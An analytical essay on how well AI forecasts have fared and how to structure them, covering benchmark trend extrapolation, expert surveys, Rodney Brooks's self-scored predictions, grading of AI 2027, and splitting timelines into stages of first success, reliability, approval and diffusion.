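Forecasts that simply extend a trend have done well in the past. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts from a large 2022 tournament on existential risk. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed nothing would change. The algorithms did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities,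 which does not describe AI benchmarks well.

Extending a trend also requires choosing where it starts. Scores can't rise past 100%, so extending the odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved) makes more sense than extending the score itself. On FrontierMath, going from 2% to 40.7% during 2025 multiplied the odds by about 34, and nine more months at that rate would give a score of 91%. But OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the starting score to 24% while the survey was open. From there the odds only doubled during 2025, and the same method gives 55% for September 2026. The actual score of 94% is much closer to the projection from 2%, but a forecaster at the end of 2025 could reasonably have chosen either starting point.

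### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran the survey again in 2024. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024, and their median date for AI to solve a Millennium problem was about 2054, four years later than the 2023 figure implied. Todd dates the first AI solution of a Millennium problem to September 2026. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem, came that November.

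Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI critic, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

A median of 2054 leaves some chance of a much earlier date, so one early success does not prove that the researchers were unreasonable. But AI progress in mathematics may be especially easy to underestimate, because a single success is enough to meet the milestone. Anyone who assumed that AI would first have to become a dependable mathematician would have given too late a date.

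### Company leaders and dated predictions

Todd found that events company leaders had expected within 6 months typically took 6 to 18 months. Prominent public predictions about AI look much less accurate on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one of the five settled by September had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Hinton's claim about radiologists and predictions that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and that agents would join the workforce that year.

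The two results are compatible. The site counts a prediction as a miss whether the event comes a month late or never happens, whereas Todd considers how late it was. The site also collects the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than most. Five cases are too few to judge company leaders as a group, and Hinton did not make his prediction on behalf of a company selling AI to hospitals.

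Forecasters can also be judged against a date that was not their best estimate. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. By Todd's account, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. A reader who took 2027 for the median would expect superhuman AI too early, even if the forecast proved correct.

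### How Brooks scores his own predictions

In 2018 Brooks made predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and human spaceflight, and many readers thought him very pessimistic. He has promised to keep reviewing the predictions every year until 2050. In January 2026 he concluded that they had held up "pretty well", although he had been a little too optimistic overall.

Brooks's record is less impressive than it sounds because many of his predictions were hard to get wrong. Some give a year by which something will happen, but others, marked "NET" for "no earlier than", give only a year before which it will not. A NET prediction can fail only if the event happens before that year. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2050" beside every ambitious technology of 2018 would also have an excellent record so far, without knowing much about the technologies. Because Brooks gives dates without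 probabilities, nobody can check whether he was more confident about the predictions that came true.

In 2025 he also added a scoring category called "hemming and hawing" for cases, such as Waymo's service in San Francisco, where something he had expected to take much longer appears to have happened, but with people helping out of sight. The distinction is real, but he introduced it after the event, in a case that would otherwise have counted against him. It would be fairer to score driverless taxis and taxis that need no human help as separate claims. Taxis with nobody in the driver's seat arrived earlier than he expected, while all of them still need some human help.

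Vague wording helped another of Brooks's predictions succeed. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that someone had already written the key paper. Large language models fit this well, since the paper behind them appeared in 2017. Brooks admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea language models would be the big thing.

Brooks deserves credit for leaving the original text unchanged and for publishing his mistakes, and he even reports one he nearly made. In 2018 he almost predicted that the price of Bitcoin, then around $13,000, would fall below $200, but he decided he knew too little about the subject. But his five new predictions for the decade to 2036 will be harder to score. The one about robot hands, for example, gives no measure of "pathetic" dexterity.

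### Whether software forecasts run slow and physical ones fast

The scored forecasts suggest that people underestimate how quickly software will improve and overestimate how quickly machines will spread in the physical world. Expert panels underestimated AI in mathematics and programming, while every self-driving prediction on Brooks's chart that had come due was wrong.

But most of the physical forecasts came from executives around 2017, and most of the software forecasts came from panels between 2023 and 2026. Executives promoting a product have more reason to be optimistic than anonymous survey respondents. Because the two sets differ in source and date as well as technology, comparing them can't by itself show that the type of technology is why the forecasts turned out differently.

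A better test is to compare similar groups' forecasts for both kinds of work. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the same four occupations in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The expected dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were later in the two recent surveys than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier. This supports the pattern, since the first three jobs involve the most physical work and AI research is done mainly on computers.

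The respondents' other answers give less support to the idea that forecasters habitually underestimate software. Grace and colleagues could compare forecasts for 18 individual tasks with those from 2016, and respondents in the recent surveys gave later dates for 15 of them. Capability forecasts have also been too early before, as when Simon expected a computer chess champion thirty years too soon. The overly late forecasts since 2023 may therefore reflect an unusually fast period in AI more than a lasting habit.

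There are exceptions on the physical side as well, since driverless taxis and frequent Falcon 9 flights both came sooner than Brooks expected.

The use of AI, as well as its capabilities, has sometimes grown faster than forecasters expected. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

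The AI Digest's forecasters also missed on revenue, by much more than on most of the benchmarks. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but many forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple. The companies were actually earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, so that would have given at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

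Todd's median forecast for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may have been too optimistic.

Revenue probably grew so quickly because customers had to change very little. A programmer can start paying for an AI agent in an afternoon, and a company can buy more of the agent's work without new buildings or equipment. A robotaxi company, by contrast, needs cars, depots and permission to operate in each city. As with earlier technologies, the changes adopters have to make seem to explain these results better than a simple division between capability and use.

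Revenue measures how much customers pay, and a few heavy users can account for a large share of it, so high revenue does not show that AI is dependable or that most people use it for most of their work. Even if every customer were American, an annual rate of $100 billion would equal only about 0.3% of the US economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026.

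## How to weight each kind of claim in a forecast

A forecaster combining these kinds of evidence should first decide which sense of "can" the conclusion depends on. If the worry is that AI will help someone design a pandemic virus, one success is enough. A forecast that AI will speed up AI research depends on use inside a few laboratories. A hospital choosing equipment needs to know when a system will be ready for the public, and an economist forecasting unemployment needs to know when it will be in wide use.

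Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, make a similar distinction between ways that AI could cause a catastrophe. A system's cost and versatility matter a lot if the danger comes from AI doing a great deal of ordinary work, but hardly at all if the system has to design a lethal weapon only once. They estimate a 0.4% chance that, by 2043, AI will be deployed at scale and do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They consider expensive superhuman AI much easier to achieve, so the 0.4% does not apply to very capable AI in general.

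### Writing the date as a sum of stages

The forecaster can then estimate the date by summing the lengths of up to four stages: first success, required reliability, approval and production, and diffusion. The forecaster gives each stage a range and leaves out any that the conclusion doesn't depend on.

Suppose a laboratory has just shown that a robot can fill 90% of a hospital pharmacy's medicine trays correctly, but mistakes are so costly that it needs a 99.99% success rate to break even. Failures then have to fall from one tray in 10 to one in 10,000, a thousandfold cut that requires about ten halvings. That would take about 5 years if failures halve every six months, or 20 years if they halve every two years.

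| Stage | Fast | Slow | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 0 years | 0 years | Already happened |
| From 90% to 99.99% | 5 years | 20 years | Ten halvings of the failure rate |
| Approval and production | 2 years | 5 years | Assumed for this example |
| Diffusion | 10 years | 30 years | Earlier technologies took a median of 18 years from market to wide use |
| Total | 17 years | 55 years | |

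On these figures, the robot would be ready for hospitals in 7 to 25 years and in wide use in 17 to 55.

If the stages are independent, adding up the ends like this makes the total range too wide, because the stages are unlikely to be all fast or all slow. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the true figure and each stage follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 80% range for the total is roughly 22 to 48 years. But stages often share causes, which would widen the range again. For example, better AI might improve the robot and also help engineers design its factory.

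Stages can also overlap. Suppose the makers apply for approval and start building a factory once the robot reaches 99.9%. At the faster rate of improvement, it reaches 99.9% after 3.3 years and 99.99% after 5, and approval and production finish shortly afterwards. At the slower rate, approval and production finish after about 18 years, but the robot doesn't reach 99.99% until year 20. The robot is then ready in about 5 to 20 years instead of 7 to 25.

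The wording of a question can add a stage that has nothing to do with the technology. LEAP, the expert panel, asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the project, explains his answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030 because the institute offering the prizes waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. Under that rule, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't count before late 2028. A low forecast for 2027 was sensible even for someone who expected a proof very soon.

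### The same forecast when checking is cheap

Suppose an AI system that writes small programs also gets 90% of them right, and the customer's automatic tests catch every mistake. If attempts are independent, the chance that four in a row all fail is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. By allowing up to three retries, the customer can get 99.99% reliability on the first day, with only about 1.1 attempts per program on average. The stage that took the pharmacy robot 5 to 20 years takes almost no time here.

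Retries don't eliminate every error. If 1% of the programs are beyond the system's ability, retries can't raise its success rate above 99%. And if the tests miss one wrong program in a hundred, about 0.1% of the accepted programs will be wrong, even with more retries. The customer would then gain more from better tests than from a few more attempts.

The first success probably also comes sooner when results are easy to check. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach summarises an interview in which Andrej Karpathy says that AI improves fastest at tasks with reliably checkable results, because those results give a clearer signal for training. A company can also release software without building a factory, so most of the remaining wait is for customers to change how they work.

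### What each kind of evidence should change

Each kind of evidence bears on some stages and not others, so a forecaster should update only the stages it bears on.

| Evidence | What it should change | What it should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | The chance that a first success is possible at all | The length of every stage |
| Demonstration | The date of first success, for that task and those conditions | The time to reach high reliability, unless the makers report every trial |
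| Benchmark | The estimated rate of improvement on similar tasks | Approval, production and diffusion |
| Field trial | Reliability, cost and human help in that setting | Reliability in other settings, and the rate of very rare failures |
| Fleet record | Readiness within the operating domain, and the pace of production | Readiness elsewhere, and other companies' systems |
| Expert survey | The starting range, when there is little direct evidence | Any stage that the survey question excluded |

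For example, suppose the pharmacy robot filled 3,000 trays in a working hospital without a mistake. By the rule of three, its success rate is probably at least 99.9%, so it has already reached two of the three missing nines. This would take 3 to 13 years off the reliability stage. It would not change the 10 to 30 years for diffusion, because other hospitals would still have to buy the robot and reorganise their pharmacies around it.

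A video of the robot filling one tray perfectly would change the forecast much less, especially if nobody knew how many takes the makers had filmed. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks warns that people who see an AI system do one task immediately estimate its ability at related tasks, and usually estimate far too high.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026), Kokotajlo used an existence proof to argue that very fast economic growth is possible. He pointed out that rabbits and grass reproduce in weeks, so he sees no reason why an economy couldn't grow by more than 10% a year. This is a good reply to an economist who calls such growth impossible, but it doesn't show how long people would need to build machines that reproduce that quickly.

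Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to give each stage a separate range. In a scenario he wrote in 2021, he expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024. It got worse, and he accepts that he overestimated how fast companies could build new chip factories. But he underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots in 2026. Because he was too early about factories and too late about software, moving all his dates in the same direction would have made some of them worse.

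Forecasts based on benchmarks need the most frequent revision. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of AI time horizons that seemed clearly too low by early March.

### Testing forecasters' rules of thumb

Todd found that what company leaders said was six months away typically took 6 to 18 months, which suggests a rule of thumb of multiplying the predicted wait by one to three. At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. The rule would stretch that to between 18 and 54 months, and OpenAI's AI solved one after about 20.

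Todd's rule of tripling the promised wait fails for Musk's promise in April 2019 of a million robotaxis the following year. Even if he meant the end of that year, tripling the wait gives the spring of 2024, and he still hasn't delivered them. The rule comes from 18 months of rapid progress, mostly in software, so it is reasonable for announcements about new models but not for products that need factories and permits. A multiplier also can't account for promises that never come true.

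In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At those rates, a year of the scenario takes 16 to 18 months. But in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by more than the scenario had predicted for that date, which put reality five months ahead on this measure. METR's estimate is very uncertain, but even if it is off, applying a fixed multiplier to the scenario's timeline would be wrong if AI keeps accelerating AI research.

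Reference classes can work well when the forecaster matches them to the right stage. Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland used the spread of other technologies and Waymo's growth to assume that this share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert on the panel expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Waymo's weekly rides have grown at most about 1.9-fold a year since April 2025, so Mayland's forecast looks closer so far.

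Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to take a new capability from city to city and deal with each city's regulations. But his 40% forecast for 2030 on the Millennium problem was about twice the panel's median. He expected slower diffusion and faster capability gains than the panel did, and so far he has been closer to right on both.

A reference class is much weaker evidence when it contains only one or two cases. In 2025, a sceptic argued that a new approach to AI was extremely unlikely to go from first idea to human-level AI within seven years. Critics replied that language models had gone from a few little-known papers in 2018 to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The sceptic answered that neural networks had taken about four decades to go from backpropagation, the method used to train them,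 to their success in image recognition. Neither example ends in human-level AI, and together they support a wide range of dates, so they don't justify great confidence that seven years is too short.

*Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* gives a rule for discounting robot demonstrations. Brooks allows at least ten years of steady improvement to get from a laboratory demonstration to a cheap product that works 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for each extra nine. By this rule, the pharmacy robot would take at least 20 years, the slow end of its range, to reach 99.99%. His reason is that graduate students do everything they can to get a robot through a demonstration, while a customer's robot has to work on its 8,354th attempt without their help.

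Brooks bases his rule of one nine of reliability per decade on almost five decades of experience, not on a count of cases. Google's cars fit the rule fairly well, since ten years passed between their ten test routes and Waymo's first public driverless service. Karpathy's guess of two or three nines in five years at Tesla is four to six times as fast. The rule is a sensible slow estimate for robots, but it would be badly wrong for the program-writing system, which gains three nines from a few retries.

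### Models that separate capability from adoption

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that distinguishes the tasks AI can do from how much of that work it actually does. One part converts investment into effective compute, a second converts effective compute into automated work, and a third calculates how the automation affects the economy and therefore how much people invest next.

Between a starting level of effective compute, C₀, and the level needed to automate everything, T, the share of tasks that AI can do is

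f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

where C is current effective compute and f₀ is the share already automated. Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and T is 10,000 times C₀. When effective compute has grown 100-fold, it is halfway to T on a logarithmic scale, so AI can do 55% of tasks.

This doesn't mean that AI does 55% of the work. For each task, *GATE* calculates the number of "digital workers" by dividing the computing power available to run AI by the amount needed to do one person's work. If chips are scarce, there may be few digital workers even for tasks that AI can do. Building chips and other equipment too quickly also raises costs, and tasks that people still have to do can limit the output of the whole economy.

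*GATE* covers production better than the other stages. It leaves out regulations that could keep AI out of jobs such as judging, and it assumes a planner who makes the best investments for the typical household. It also treats each task as either possible for AI or not, so it omits the years between 90% and 99.99% reliability. Its dates for widespread automation are therefore likely to be early, unless the user sets T high enough to allow for those years.

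The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, separates capability from adoption through its choice of milestone. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI that the leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. This milestone tests readiness inside one company, since no company would make that choice for a system that only occasionally worked. It does not require regulators to approve the system or anyone else to use it.

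*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) clarifies that the group's dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group's earlier material had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some of the forecasters had left them out. Anyone who wants to know when the milestone will actually arrive has to add an estimate of those delays.

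The group's simplest method starts with how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the date around May 2028. If the speed-up in August was only 1.04-fold, which he considers roughly a lower bound, the date moves to 2030.

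The full model can also use time horizons or company revenue, and all these methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo considers this some reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Using revenue also makes a forecast of capability depend partly on adoption, because revenue can rise when a company uses more of its chips to serve customers, even if its models are no better.

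In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Even if they are right, most offices could still be full of people in 2028. Their predictions should therefore shift a forecast of wide use less than a forecast of capability, but still shift it somewhat, because such an AI could also shorten the stages between capability and wide use.

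### Whether splitting a forecast makes it too late

Some critics think that dividing a forecast into stages makes its dates too late or its probabilities too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

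The multiplication was correct, but the inputs were probably wrong. A forecaster estimating the chance of passing a late stage has to assume that Trump has passed all the earlier ones, and a candidate who has done that is much stronger than he seemed at the start. People also tend to avoid very high probabilities, which matters a lot over many stages. Ten stages at 80% each give an overall chance of 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%. Some stages may also turn out to be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth.

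Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who multiplied ten probabilities to get their 0.4%, anticipated this objection. They say their stages don't depend on any particular design for AI, and that each probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages. For instance, they assume that a world on course for such AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does. This is a fair defence of the method, though a reader can still think they adjusted the later probabilities too little.

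"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to get 0.4%, but this result depends heavily on which steps the conclusion needs. Three of the ten are running AI for less than $25 an hour, building cheap and capable robots, and greatly expanding the production of chips and power. A danger that requires only one success might need none of these three. Leaving them out and keeping the other seven figures raises the chance to about 9%, more than 20 times as high. This is only a rough estimate, because the remaining probabilities would change too.

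Adding up durations can bias a forecast in similar ways. A cautious person may add a margin to every stage, or assume that each starts only when the last has finished. One check is to estimate the whole wait separately. The middle estimate for the pharmacy robot is about 32 years, the same as the median lag that Gross and colleagues found. This match is mildly reassuring, although the diffusion range came from the same study. Mayland also uses a "pre-mortem", in which he imagines his forecast has failed and asks whether it was more likely too optimistic or too pessimistic.

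### Preparing before a system is ready

In the 2025 dispute over whether human-level AI by 2032 was extremely unlikely, one of the sceptic's critics objected that a threat can deserve work at a probability of 10%, 1% or sometimes less. By this argument, people don't need to wait until AI is ready, or even likely to be ready soon, before preparing for a risk.

Suppose preparations cost $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. They are worth making, on average, if the chance of the loss is above 1%. If the preparations also take ten years and the early end of the forecast is seven years away, waiting for a more certain forecast could leave too little time.

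The critic also rejected waiting to prepare until the time left equals the time needed, because nobody will know either figure until it is too late. The sceptic replied that when human-level AI will arrive and when to start preparing are separate questions, and that someone could favour starting 50 years ahead. Both points are sound. Reasons to prepare early aren't evidence that human-level AI will arrive early, and preparation may still be urgent even if the median date is late.

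People preparing for a risk should use the forecast for the sense of "can" that the danger requires, and look at the early end of its range. If a danger needs only one success, years of expected delay in approval or diffusion give them no extra time. The case for preparing early is strongest for measures that are cheap or take a long time, and weaker for expensive ones that people could put in place quickly once the danger was closer.
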